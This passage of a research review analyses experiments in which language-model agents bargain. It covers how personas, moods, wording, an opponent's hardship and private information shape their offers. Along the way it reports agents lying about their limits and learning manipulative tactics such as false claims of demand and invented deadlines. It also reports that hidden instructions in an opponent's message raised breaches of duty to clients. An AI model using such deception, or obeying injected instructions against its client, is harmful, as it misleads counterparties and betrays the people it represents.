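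Agents reached a deal in 64.3% of the single-issue games and 89% of the multi-issue ones. In the single-issue games, where they divided only money, agents low in agreeableness or openness reached deals least often but earned the most from the deals they made. Against highly agreeable opponents, disagreeable agents averaged $67 when they moved first and $59 when they moved second. Outcomes were much closer in the multi-issue games, where agreeable agents did well by finding good trades. Noh and Chang associate high openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism with fair play, and low agreeableness and openness with what they call rational play.

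The high returns to disagreeable agents count only the games that ended in a deal. An average of $67 per deal is better than a certain $50 only if at least about three-quarters of the games end in a deal.

Noh and Chang conclude that models may have built-in guardrails that make them fair by default, but that a prompt can "jailbreak" them into exploiting agreeable opponents. Their design can't establish that models are fair by default, because every agent was given a personality. Every prompt also included an instruction to maximise profit and an example turn in which a player tries to "lowball" its opponent, demanding $75 of the $100 in the single-issue game, and six apples, five bananas and six crepes in the multi-issue one. Fair play in spite of that example is some evidence of a tendency towards fairness. But some agents had prompts that described them as "willing to help others" or "governed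 by conscience", and these phrases could have made them play fairly.

They also suggest that the agents' irrationality may protect people from exploitation. Of the 130 multi-issue games that reached the final round, 64 ended with an agent refusing the last offer and getting nothing. These refusals may be spite, or the agents may be imitating the example turn, which includes the sentence "I won't accept a worse offer".

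The disagreeable agent's prompt described it as "aggressive" and "competitive", while the agreeable agent's prompt included "yields under conflict" and "defers". Given those instructions, a $67 share is unsurprising, though harsh compared with an equal split. It would be exploitation only if the disagreeable agent demanded more because its opponent was agreeable. The prompts did not include the opponent's personality, so the first player's opening demand can't have depended on it. Later demands could have, since an agent might notice that its opponent concedes easily. But the payoffs alone don't show whether the disagreeable agent raised its demands or kept them the same while its opponent conceded. "Jailbreak" is also the wrong word, because it normally means getting round a model's safety training, and here the model behaved as its prompt described.

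Other researchers have found that assigned personalities affect how models describe themselves. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents' scores on a Big Five questionnaire matched their assigned profiles. This is an easy test, because the questions ask almost directly for the adjectives in the prompt. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), a study of price negotiation, assigns personalities to control for personality while studying something else, as experimenters do with human volunteers.

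### Sadness and sympathy

An experimenter can also change a model's mood without changing its character or goals. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, did this mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. They either described an emotional persona or situation in the prompt and asked the model to simulate the feeling, or altered the model's internal activity directly.

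Qwen3 gave more in the dictator game when sad than when in a neutral mood. As a responder in the ultimatum game, it also rejected more unfair offers when sad. Tak and colleagues cite human experiments with the same two results. A stronger concern for fair division explains both results better than the idea that sadness made the model softer, since a softer model should have accepted more bad offers. In both games the model was the sad player, and the other player had no troubles for it to respond to.

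In another task, Qwen3 chose how much assistance to give people on welfare, who had a need it could respond to. In the cited human studies, sad people allocate more than people in a neutral mood, and angry people allocate less. Prompting Qwen3 with an emotion did not consistently raise or lower the amount it allocated.

After an emotional prompt, a model's reasoning often reads as if it were playing a part. Tak and colleagues describe models deliberating neutrally, then bringing in the emotion at the end as a premise for the decision. In their illustration, the model works out that a gamble has the higher expected value and then declines it "since the user wants me to show fear". The effects were often extreme. With fear in the prompt, Qwen3 almost never gambled, however good the odds. They also found that for many tasks, steering a model's mood changed little more than its style unless it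 reasoned before answering. Reasoning seems to help a model work out how the requested mood should affect what it does.

Mood prompts affect models differently. *Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 followed human emotional patterns closely, especially in bargaining games. GPT-4 behaved more rationally, except when the prompted mood was anger.

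None of these experiments includes an instruction to sympathise with the opponent. The closest are the selfless character, who is willing to give everything to others, and Noh and Chang's agreeable personality, which is "tender-minded, easily moved". Both describe an attitude to people in general, and neither game gives the agent a reason to feel sympathy. Telling a seller to care how one particular buyer fares could have quite a different effect, particularly if the seller knew that the buyer was in trouble.

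### The same game in other words

Rewording a game can change a model's choices as much as giving the model a character. Robinson and Burden used Llama 3.3 to write short stories with the incentives of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They varied the topic, the relationship between the parties, and whether the world was real or imaginary, with 100 stories for each combination. GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of cases, with neutral acquaintances in 61% and with enemies in 44%, although a selfish player would defect regardless of the relationship. Llama 3.3's own choices varied less, from 54% cooperation with allies to 40% with enemies.

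Some combinations produced much bigger changes. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time when the story was set in the real world and 37% when it was set in an imaginary one. Models often identified the game's structure, and some called it a prisoner's dilemma, but their choices varied just as much when they did.

The stories leave out the payoff numbers so that a model cannot simply recite a textbook answer, but this makes it harder to be sure that the game stays the same. In one printed example, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank must choose between strict and flexible terms for loans. If both choose strict terms, they achieve moderate success and a sense of accomplishment. If only one switches to flexible terms, it gains a short-term boost to its reputation. Nothing in the story makes the boost worth more than the success, so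 a self-interested director could sensibly cooperate. Some of the extra cooperation with allies may come from stories in which cooperating seemed to serve the model's own interests better.

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests 82 models on two wordings of an imaginary vote. People who choose A always survive, while people who choose B survive only if enough others choose B too. The first wording says that choosing A means surviving, and that choosing B means dying if fewer than half choose it. The second says that everyone survives if most people choose B, and that the B voters die if most choose A. Models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second. The fourteen Claude models sometimes gave no valid answer, but every valid answer they gave was A with the first wording and B with the second. DeepSeek's models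 changed least, choosing B in 25% of trials with the first wording and 35% with the second.

Wang and Zhang call the two wordings logically equivalent, and they nearly are, but a model given the second has to work out that A is safe, which is explicit in the first. Part of the reversal may therefore come from models that failed to identify the safe option, and the rest from models that identified it but still followed the text's emphasis. Although the task isn't bargaining, it shows that a small rewording can reverse a model's choice, and a negotiation prompt with a backstory, a goal and a price limit contains many more details whose wording could do the same.

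These experiments measure how steerable a model is. This matters in practice because whoever deploys a bargaining agent writes its prompt, and the other party usually never sees it. But if a model is greedy when told to be, that doesn't show it would be greedy without the instruction. Yadav and colleagues and Noh and Chang both infer the model's own inclinations from the difference between how it is told to behave and how it does behave, and both suggest a built-in tendency towards fairness. They may be right, but a stubborn opponent or a contradictory instruction can produce the same difference. Neither study includes an agent with no assigned character, which would show how the model behaves by default.

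## Experiments in which one side is in difficulty

To find out whether a model takes advantage of an opponent in trouble, an experimenter has to put the opponent in trouble and watch the offers. In an early attempt from 2024, a model that begged got a better deal than one that didn't, which is the opposite of exploitation.

### Begging for a better deal

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduces NegotiationArena, a platform where two language models bargain over several rounds. In one set of experiments, both players ran on a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Player 1 always had ordinary instructions. Player 2 had either ordinary instructions or those plus an extra line such as "You must fake being desperate. Supplicate and beg to get more dollars." Each pairing played 80 games in each of three settings.

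Bianchi and colleagues report that Player 2 raised its payoffs by 20% against the standard GPT-4 by feigning desperation. Its average payoff and win rate rose in all three games, where a win means ending up with more than the other player and ties don't count. The rules, limits and number of rounds were the same whether or not Player 2 begged, so the claimed difficulty was payoff-irrelevant. It appeared only in Player 2's messages, after GPT-4 had made its opening offer, and GPT-4 then made concessions.

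They don't say which game the 20% comes from, and the three games differ greatly in how large a gain is possible. In a multi-round ultimatum game, Player 1 started with $100 and either player could make counteroffers. When both players were ordinary copies of GPT-4, they nearly always split the money equally, and Player 2 averaged about $49 and never got more than $50. A gain of 20% would give a begging Player 2 about $59. In the sales game, Player 2 was a buyer who valued an object at 60 units, and the seller's cost was 40. GPT-4 buyers without any special prompt paid an average of only 41 across different sellers, so begging could add at most about 5% to their payoff unless the sellers sold at a loss.

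The third game gives the clearest example of a model giving units away for nothing. Each player had 30 units, split between two resources in opposite proportions, and wanted as many total units as possible. Any trade that gave one player more units left the other with fewer, so a player who begged and came out ahead had received units for nothing. But GPT-4 also played this game badly when neither player begged. It often offered ten units for three, and in one sample of its reasoning it called a total of 29 an improvement on 30.

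The begging Player 2 may have done better simply because it kept asking, though sympathy is the more obvious explanation. Another version of Player 2 was told to be cunning and to humiliate and insult its opponent. It got more than half the money in 82% of the ultimatum games that had a winner, and sympathy is not a plausible explanation for that result. Both prompts told Player 2 to get more. An ordinary Player 2 had no such instruction, and in one sample of its reasoning it calls half the money "a very generous initial offer" and accepts. A cunning player that received the same offer demanded $70 and eventually got $65.

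Insults were risky, though, because some games ended without a deal, which kept the cunning player's average payoff at about $49. If it made $65 in every successful game, about a quarter of its games must have failed. Begging raised the average payoff as well as the win rate, so it seems to have put off fewer opponents. Testing a Player 2 that politely kept asking for more, with no story of distress, would show how much of the gain came from persistence.

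*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) describes a similar buy-and-sell game with a desperate character, who exaggerates hardship to win sympathy, and a control with no assigned personality. It warns that too much emotional pressure can make an opponent resist. In one reasoning sample, a model considers pushing its opponent further but worries that they "might walk away out of desperation or dignity". Its concern is that the deal might fail, not that the opponent might suffer. This single sample is weak evidence that a model can go easy on a desperate opponent out of self-interest.

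### Sellers who need cash quickly

Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, tested a seller's need for money with a much newer model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. They mainly asked whether the same instructions produce the same behaviour in English and Korean. They took twelve scenarios from a collection of haggling tasks based on Craigslist, two each for housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics. Separate copies of the model played the buyer and the seller. Each knew the listing price and had a private target price. The seller opened at the listing price, and the two alternated for up to sixteen turns.

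In half the negotiations, the seller's prompt also included the sentence "You need the cash quickly." The buyer's prompt left this out. The sentence suggests that the seller is impatient, but it did not change either side's target or penalize delay.

The buyers' instructions also varied. Cooperative buyers were told to concede readily and finish quickly. Headstrong buyers were told to hold to their target and concede slowly, and only when the deal seemed at risk. Neutral buyers got no extra instruction. Two languages, two levels of urgency, three kinds of buyer and twelve scenarios, with three runs of each combination, gave 432 negotiations. Two of the English ones failed for technical reasons.

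Urgency raised the agreement rate from 50.0% to 79.9%. The table shows the deals and the mean normalised price, where 0 is the buyer's target and 1 is the seller's.

| Language and buyer | Deals, no urgency | Deals, urgent seller | Price, no urgency | Price, urgent seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, cooperative | 36 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 0.939 | 0.751 |
| English, neutral | 4 of 36 | 14 of 36 | 0.270 | 0.092 |
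| English, headstrong | 5 of 36 | 18 of 34 | 0.705 | 0.320 |
| Korean, cooperative | 35 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0.704 | 0.428 |
| Korean, neutral | 18 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 0.251 | 0.040 |
| Korean, headstrong | 10 of 36 | 33 of 36 | 0.122 | 0.034 |

The price fell in every row, but this can't show that the buyers demanded more because of the sellers' need. Only the sellers were told about the need, and a buyer could learn of it only if the seller brought it up. A seller that reads that it needs cash quickly has a reason to lower its price, and may do so even if the buyer knows nothing about the need.

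The pattern of deals fits sellers making concessions while buyers held their positions. The prompts gave the model a target price, but many buyers treated it as an absolute limit. When neutral English-speaking buyers faced sellers without urgency, 32 of the 36 negotiations broke down, and in 28 of those the buyer walked away, usually within eight turns. There is no deal if the buyer won't go above its target and the seller won't come down to it. Once needy sellers do come down, there are many more deals at prices near 0, as the table shows for neutral buyers.

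A buyer trying to exploit the seller's need would have tried to pay less than its target. Eom and Khandwekar did not cut off prices below 0, so such deals would have lowered the averages. The averages of 0.040 and 0.034 could include a few such deals but don't suggest that buyers routinely pushed beyond their targets. However, a buyer that has reached the price in its prompt may see no reason to ask for a lower one, so this was not a good test of how far it would have gone.

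Selection can also change the average price, because only completed deals have one. In the second row, the number of deals rose from four to fourteen and the average price fell from 0.270 to 0.092. If every deal counts equally and the original four prices stayed the same, the ten extra deals would need to average only about 0.02 to produce that fall. Urgency could therefore have lowered the average without lowering the price of any existing deal. For neutral Korean-speaking buyers, the seventeen extra deals would need to average about −0.18, well below the buyers' own targets, so selection alone is a much less plausible explanation there.

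Selection is hardly a problem with cooperative buyers, because almost all of their negotiations ended in a deal whether or not the seller was in need. When the seller was in need, their prices fell from 0.939 to 0.751 in English and from 0.704 to 0.428 in Korean. This is the study's best evidence that a seller's need lowered the price. But these buyers were instructed to make concessions, so they are unlikely to have exploited the sellers, and the simplest explanation is that the sellers themselves conceded more.

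The buyers' offers would be more informative than the final prices. If buyers offered less after a seller mentioned needing cash than they did at the same stage with other sellers, that would be evidence of exploitation. Eom and Khandwekar compare opening offers between languages and find almost no difference, but they don't compare offers to urgent sellers with offers to others. They have published the transcripts, so someone else could make that comparison.

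The Korean results also show how much a seller's response can depend on wording. Urgency raised agreement by about 22 percentage points in English and 38 in Korean, although the difference between the languages was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all conditions, 77.3% of Korean negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 52.5% of English ones. Buyers opened at nearly the same prices in both languages, but Korean-speaking sellers conceded more, by about 35% of the distance between the two targets. The prompts were in Korean too, so the sentence about cash may simply have sounded more urgent in translation.

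In a repeat of the experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash on both sides, urgency increased agreement by 44.4 points, from about 19% to 64% (calculated from the total of 180 deals in 432 negotiations). Agreement was again higher in Korean, by 13.9 points, but the confidence interval reached down to zero. The repeat supports the finding that urgent sellers make more deals, but it can't confirm the fall in price in the same way. Qwen's cooperative buyers reached a deal only 49% of the time in English and 64% in Korean, so even their prices depend heavily on which negotiations succeeded.

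Urgency can raise sellers' prices instead of lowering them. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers in simulated markets set significantly higher prices when an authority figure put them under urgent pressure than when they had no such pressure. A personal need for cash suggests selling quickly, while pressure from a superior may suggest that results matter, so the two prompts could easily have opposite effects on a seller's prices. Treating "urgency" as one variable across these studies would therefore be a mistake.

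### Weakness without lower limits

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) varied both sides' strength in negotiations over a house. The seller would never accept less than $225,000 and the buyer would never pay more than $235,000, so they always had $10,000 to divide. Each of four small OpenAI models, all since superseded, bargained with a copy of itself.

A weak seller was told that the economy was in recession and that it wanted to sell the property "come what may". A weak buyer had young children, a wife who kept asking for a new house, and no other leads. Strong sellers had high demand and no need to sell soon, and strong buyers had several similar houses to choose from and were in no hurry. In the prompts that Shah and colleagues print, each party sees only its own description.

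They also ran the negotiations with and without details about the house and recent sales nearby. The table gives the median price, in thousands of dollars, for the four scenarios in which only one side was strong or weak. Each cell lists the median with those details first, then the median without them.

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 / 225.0 | 232.5 / 225.0 | 230.0 / 225.0 | 233.8 / 225.0 |
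| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 / 232.5 | 235.0 / 232.5 | 235.0 / 231.0 | 235.0 / 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 / 225.0 | 225.0 / 225.0 | 225.0 / 227.5 | 225.0 / 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 / 225.0 | 235.0 / 225.0 | 235.0 / 225.0 | 233.8 / 225.0 |

Weak sellers never got less than strong ones. The median was the same in seven of the eight comparisons, and in the eighth, o4-mini's weak seller got $8,700 more. Weak buyers paid more than strong ones in two comparisons, less in two and the same in four. (The text of the paper counts fewer prices at the ends of the range than its own table shows, so individual cells deserve some caution.)

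The models' opening offers were no better adjusted to which side was weak. Some weak sellers still opened at $235,000. In the version with house details, the o4-mini buyer conceded fastest when it was the strong side. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models ignored leverage. Human negotiators in the ordinary version of the game settled around the midpoint of $230,000.

Comparing the weak scenarios with that ordinary version gives another reason to doubt that leverage affected the prices. Without any description of strength or weakness, the four models' median prices were $225,000, $228,500, $225,000 and $226,300. With house details, the median rose for three of the four models when the seller was weak, and for three of the four when the buyer was weak. Leverage should lower the price when the seller is weak and raise it when the buyer is weak, so it can't explain both increases. Some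 other change in the prompts probably raised these prices.

The models may deserve less criticism than they get here. A reservation price normally reflects a party's alternatives. A buyer who won't pay more than $235,000 has the same limit with or without other leads, so the only remaining weakness is urgency, and nothing in the game penalized delay. More importantly, the opponent's prompt did not disclose the weakness, so a buyer's failure to press a desperate seller shows neither incompetence nor restraint.

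Many of these prices were also at one end of the range, which hides any response in that direction. GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, the lowest price the seller would accept, whether the seller was strong or weak, so the buyer could not get a lower price from a weak seller. GPT-4.1-nano's buyers often paid their full $235,000, so a seller couldn't get more from a weak buyer either. The equal splits in the single-offer games cause a similar problem.

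### Real and invented time pressure

To make their agents impatient, Deng and colleagues used a prompt that explicitly permits a worse price, which goes further than telling a seller that it needs cash. An agent that then concedes may just be following its instructions.

They never paired a patient agent with a busy one, but their estimates can be used to predict the result. With the discount factors they inferred, Rubinstein's formula gives a patient seller about 86% of the surplus against a busy buyer and 63% against a patient one. If they had made only the buyer busy, told the seller about it, and kept the seller's own instructions the same, they might have found a difference of around 23 points.

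One of Deng and colleagues' conditions comes closer to testing whether an agent uses its opponent's position. When both agents were busy and knew each other's limits, the seller took about 78% of the surplus. When only the buyer knew the other side's limit, the seller's share fell to about 50%. They interpret this as the buyer exploiting its information. That may be right, but the seller also had less information in the second condition. A seller that doesn't know how much the buyer can pay may ask for less than it could get, even if the buyer bargains as before. Keeping the seller uninformed in both conditions would have separated the two explanations.

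A bargainer can also invent time pressure. *EvoEmo* (2025) describes seller agents that learned manipulative tactics when a program optimised their use of emotion for payoff. One threatened to raise the price if the buyer did not commit within five rounds. Others made false claims about demand or the product's condition. These sellers tried to put the buyer in difficulty instead of exploiting one the buyer already had.

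*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested whether invented deadlines work on models. In its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a model negotiates for a client against a fixed program over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. In the false-urgency version, the program claims that its offer is about to expire, although its offers keep improving. It makes the same concessions as in a cooperative control version, so only the language differs. The model under test is therefore the side that is told of a false difficulty.

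Across seventeen open-weight models and 205 situations, false urgency had almost no effect. Liu counts a "faithful success" when the model reaches the right outcome without going below the client's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information. The average success rate was 38% in the control version and 37% with false urgency, a difference easily explained by chance. Breaches of duty rose by about one point, also within the range of chance, but by 16 points when the other side's message contained a hidden instruction aimed at the model.

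A deal slightly above the client's limit counts as a success if the model had the authority to accept it, even if the client could have got much more by waiting. Urgency could therefore have led models to accept worse prices without lowering their success rate.

The same benchmark penalises models for revealing their client's weakness. If the model mentions a deadline, a lack of alternatives or eagerness to settle, the opposing program will give up at most half the surplus above the client's original limit. If the model reveals the limit, the program offers exactly that amount. The models revealed a weakness in 0% to 13% of episodes and the limit in 2% to 80%, depending on the model. Liu programmed the other side to exploit weakness, so the clients' losses are not evidence that a language model would do so.

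Current models may be less effective than that program at exploiting opponents. Liu cites work by Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen showing that models often fail to take advantage of a reservation price they know. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents given information about the other side's preferences understood it early and accurately but did not reliably get better deals. If a model knew about an opponent's hardship and still made the same offer, it might be showing restraint, or it might just be bad at using what it knows to its advantage.

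### Debtors and the missing experiment

Debt collectors routinely negotiate with people in financial difficulty. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) simulates conversations between a creditor's agent and a debtor, using data that include the debtor's personal finances. It measures how much of the debt the creditor recovers and how efficiently, and predicts how the debtor's assets will change under the agreed plan. *Everyone is unique* (2026) argues that such simulations leave out differences in how debtors behave. It introduces DebtBench, a set of debtors with varied personas, and DebtGPT, an agent trained to pursue both long-term recovery and a good experience for the debtor.

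These are useful tests of a debt collector, but they don't isolate exploitation, because a lower demand on a debtor in hardship may recover more money. Suppose a debtor who has lost her job has a 20% chance of keeping up payments of $1,000 a month and an 80% chance of keeping up $400. The expected payment is $200 a month under the first plan and $320 under the second, so a collector that aims only to recover money should choose the gentler plan. An agent such as DebtGPT has another reason to be gentle, because its training rewards a good experience for the debtor.

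A debt-collection test could come closer by giving the debtor a hardship that makes her easier to pressure but no less able to pay. For example, she might need the debt cleared by Friday to sign a lease. The collector could then demand a larger settlement because of her deadline, and the experimenter could compare its demands with those it makes of an otherwise identical debtor who has no lease to sign.

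A limited search of work up to October 2026 found no experiment that describes the opponent's hardship in the prompt of the model making the offers while leaving its other instructions unchanged. A wider search might find one. Among the studies above, NegotiationArena comes closest, because Player 1's instructions stayed the same while it received its opponent's pleas. But the opponent was also trying harder to get more money, so the experiment changed both the opponent's bargaining and its apparent situation. NegotiationArena found greater generosity towards the pleading player.

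A small change to the sales experiment by Eom and Khandwekar would fill this gap. An experimenter could remove "You need the cash quickly" from the seller's prompt and tell the buyer that the seller needs cash quickly. The seller would have no new reason to concede, and the buyer's goal would stay the same. If the buyer's first offer then fell, the most likely cause would be what the buyer had learned about the seller. Measuring first offers would also avoid the selection problem, because the buyer makes one whether or not the two sides reach a deal.

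## Bargaining over many rounds, and training for profit

An agent that can't exploit an opponent's weakness will look kind whatever its goals, so it helps to know whether models can do this. Two experiments from 2026 offer evidence by giving one agent private information about the other and checking whether the informed agent gets a better deal.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Cosentino and colleagues had two copies of Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, negotiate the sale of a car. They had to agree on the price and nine other terms, including the delivery date, the colour, the warranty and the value of the buyer's old car. Random weights set how much each term mattered to each side. An agent's payoff was the weighted sum of the terms, rescaled so that 0 was the worst contract its limits allowed and 1 was the best. The game is only partly zero-sum, because a seller who doesn't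 care about colour can give the buyer a red car without lowering its own payoff. An agent should therefore benefit from knowing what the other side wants.

Informed agents received a ranked list of the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. Their prompt instructed them to treat the critical items as leverage, because "They need these badly", and to offer just enough for the other side to accept. Each row of the table covers 100 negotiations.

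| Who had the list | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both sides | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the list to the seller alone seems to have helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three standard errors, while the seller's loss of 0.044 is less than two, so it is safer to conclude that the list didn't help the seller than that it did harm. The buyer's gain may be overstated, because more negotiations failed when the seller had the list. If the averages cover only completed deals, as in the study's second experiment, then counting each failure as zero puts the buyer at about 0.56 whether or not the seller has the list, while the seller gets 0.39 without it and 0.31 with it. A repeat with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides gave similar results,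 with the buyer gaining 0.070 and the seller losing 0.016 when the seller had the list.

The agents did take in the information. A separate model read their reasoning and compared the preferences mentioned there with the other side's true top five. Informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time by the middle of a negotiation. That is easy for an agent with the list in its prompt, but agents without a list also did better than chance. One informed buyer bargained soundly, noting before the first offer that the seller cared little about the trade-in value or the down payment, "so those are areas I can push on".

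The agents had trouble when they made offers. For every turn in which an agent moved towards something it believed the other side wanted, Cosentino and colleagues checked whether the offer also improved the agent's position on its own top priorities. On average, that position stayed the same or got worse, and when only one side had a list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. This measure is a little unfair because the two sides always want opposite things on price. A seller that lowers its price loses on that term immediately, even if it plans to recover the loss later.

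The finished deals are better evidence. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got the option they wanted in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior didn't get a higher price in return. On average, their prices were within $1,000 of those in deals where the buyer made the concession.

In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price mentioned and was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. Psychologists call this effect of an initial number *anchoring*.

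Cosentino and colleagues then tried to improve the agents' bargaining with a template. Before each offer, an agent had to name something to concede, something to demand in return, and the package it would propose. Among informed agents, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, which could be chance in samples of this size, and the deals were no more efficient. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in, and the seller answered by offering accessories if the trade-in went back to $5,000. Either proposal would be reasonable alone, but the exchange brought the agents no closer to a deal.

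These agents failed to exploit their opponents even though their prompt included instructions for doing so, which makes deliberate restraint an unlikely explanation. But the prompt also included the line "Making a deal is important!" and, in later rounds, instructions to converge on terms that both sides could accept. A seller that gave in may have been following those lines about reaching a deal, and the study has no condition without them.

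### Knowing the other side's limit

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) gave agents the other side's reservation price, which is much easier to use than ten weighted terms. The agents traded cheap groceries. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's reservation price was random between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was random between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal was always possible. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's ask, they traded at the midpoint. If that never happened, both got nothing.

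The experiment had three information conditions. In the first, both sides knew both limits. In the second, one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range its opponent's came from. The experimenters ran this condition with each side as the better-informed one. In the third, each side knew only its own limit and the range the other's came from. Each of five models bargained with a copy of itself 80 times in every version. Nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal.

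Bargaining theory predicts that an agent who knows both sides' limits will take most of the surplus from one who doesn't. The table gives each side's average percentage of the surplus, first when both sides knew both limits and then when only that side did.

| Model | Seller, both informed | Seller, only seller informed | Buyer, both informed | Buyer, only buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.1 | 28.7 | 51.9 | 31.8 |
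| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.6 | 28.1 | 56.4 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.5 | 32.7 | 53.3 | 36.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.9 | 40.8 | 50.1 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.6 | 41.7 | 56.1 | 34.5 |

In all ten comparisons, a side did worse when its opponent knew less. The effect was largest for the two Claude models, which ran without extended thinking, but also appeared in the three models that reasoned at length. Qwen3.5-9B, the only open model, used its information roughly as well as GPT-5.5 did.

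Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to anchoring. The uninformed side opens with an extreme price, and the informed side concedes towards it. The rice example shows how this could happen. Suppose the seller's limit is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55, so an equal split would be at $2.10. A buyer that knows only the seller's range might open at the bottom of it, $1.20, without knowing that this is below the seller's limit. A seller that knows the buyer can't pay more than $2.55 has no reason to ask for more than that. If it opens at $2.55 and the two meet halfway, they trade at about $1.88 and the seller gets 25% of the surplus, not far from what the Claude sellers got.

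Conceding in this way may be rational. The theoretical prediction comes from games in which the informed side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer or use delay as a signal. When offers are simultaneous and there is a deadline, an informed seller may see that the buyer is about to hold out by mistake and concede to save the deal. Still, the experiment shows that these models don't profit from knowing the other side's limit the way a ruthless bargainer would hope to.

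The informed agents' messages suggest that they were not being generous. GPT-5.2, which was given both sides' limits, rated every negotiation in which at least one side was uninformed. It scored honesty about one's own limit from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading claims, 2 meant withholding information without misleading, and 4 meant helping the opponent against one's own interest. It scored credulity from 0 (ignoring everything the other side said) to 4 (complete trust). When only one side was informed, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, and its opponent averaged between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity.

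When neither side knew the other's limit, most models were less credulous, averaging below 2. In one of these trials, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller said it couldn't go below $2.30 for a loaf of bread, though its actual limit was $1.32. It sold the loaf at that higher price.

An agent that misstates its costs is trying to get a better price, so the informed agents' poor results look like failed attempts to profit from the other side's ignorance rather than kindness. The printed prompt gives each agent a persona and a limit but never tells it to maximise profit, and the rice seller's persona aims only for "a modest profit". Such a persona might explain a low share in general, but it can't explain why sellers did worse when the buyer knew less, because it was the same in every condition.

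### Stronger agents against weaker ones

In other experiments, some agents do take a great deal from others, but their advantage is skill. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The agents divided items, negotiated treaties, or decided together which projects to fund and who would pay. The researchers measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. More capable agents increased the joint gain and also took more from weaker opponents. Play turned from fair to exploitative at a capability level within the range of current frontier models.

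"Exploitative" here refers to the outcome. A Princeton thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), describes an index that compares what an agent gets with a fair benchmark. The benchmark is Nash's bargaining solution for items and treaties, and a rule that people pay in line with how much they value the project for shared projects. The index doesn't show whether an agent that beats the benchmark would have asked less of a stronger opponent.

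The advantage also has limits. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, longer reasoning didn't reliably improve models' deals, and more capable models did not always get better results in the most competitive games, which are the closest to zero-sum bargaining. The evidence on treaties is mixed. The thesis lists treaty bargaining among the games with the strongest signs of exploitation, but the conference paper reports that differences in capability affected it less than the other two games.

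Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, estimated how much money a weaker agent would cost its user. Their agents haggled over real electronics, vehicles and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The nine models, all old by now, ranged from GPT-3.5 to o3. As a seller, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

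Zhu and colleagues measured the difference in money by using DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself as a baseline, then replacing one side with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models. They compared the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. Buyers with the weaker agents paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with the weaker agents received 7% to 14% less. The sellers' figures are average payments, so they measure revenue, although the paper describes the loss as lost earnings. Since the goods cost the same to supply, profits must have fallen by a larger percentage.

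A few of these negotiations show a seller using what it has learned about a buyer. Some buyers had budgets above the retail price and instructions not to reveal them unless necessary. In the dialogues that Zhu and colleagues read, sellers asked for the budget early on, weaker buyers revealed it, and the sellers then raised their price towards it, sometimes above the list price. The buyers accepted without objecting. No buyer running on DeepSeek, GPT-4.1, o4-mini or o3 overpaid in this way. The sellers were exploiting the buyers' wealth and willingness to disclose it, but none of the buyers was in difficulty.

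Buyers with the lowest budgets got average discounts almost nine percentage points larger than buyers with the highest. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents with generous budgets stop haggling as soon as the price is affordable. Part of the difference is automatic, however, because a buyer who can afford only 80% of the retail price needs a discount of at least 20% to stay within budget. Sellers didn't know buyers' budgets at the start, so the result doesn't show that they were being kind to poorer buyers. The weaker agents also sometimes agreed to prices their users couldn't afford. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in about 12% of cases, and these breaches were more serious when budgets were low.

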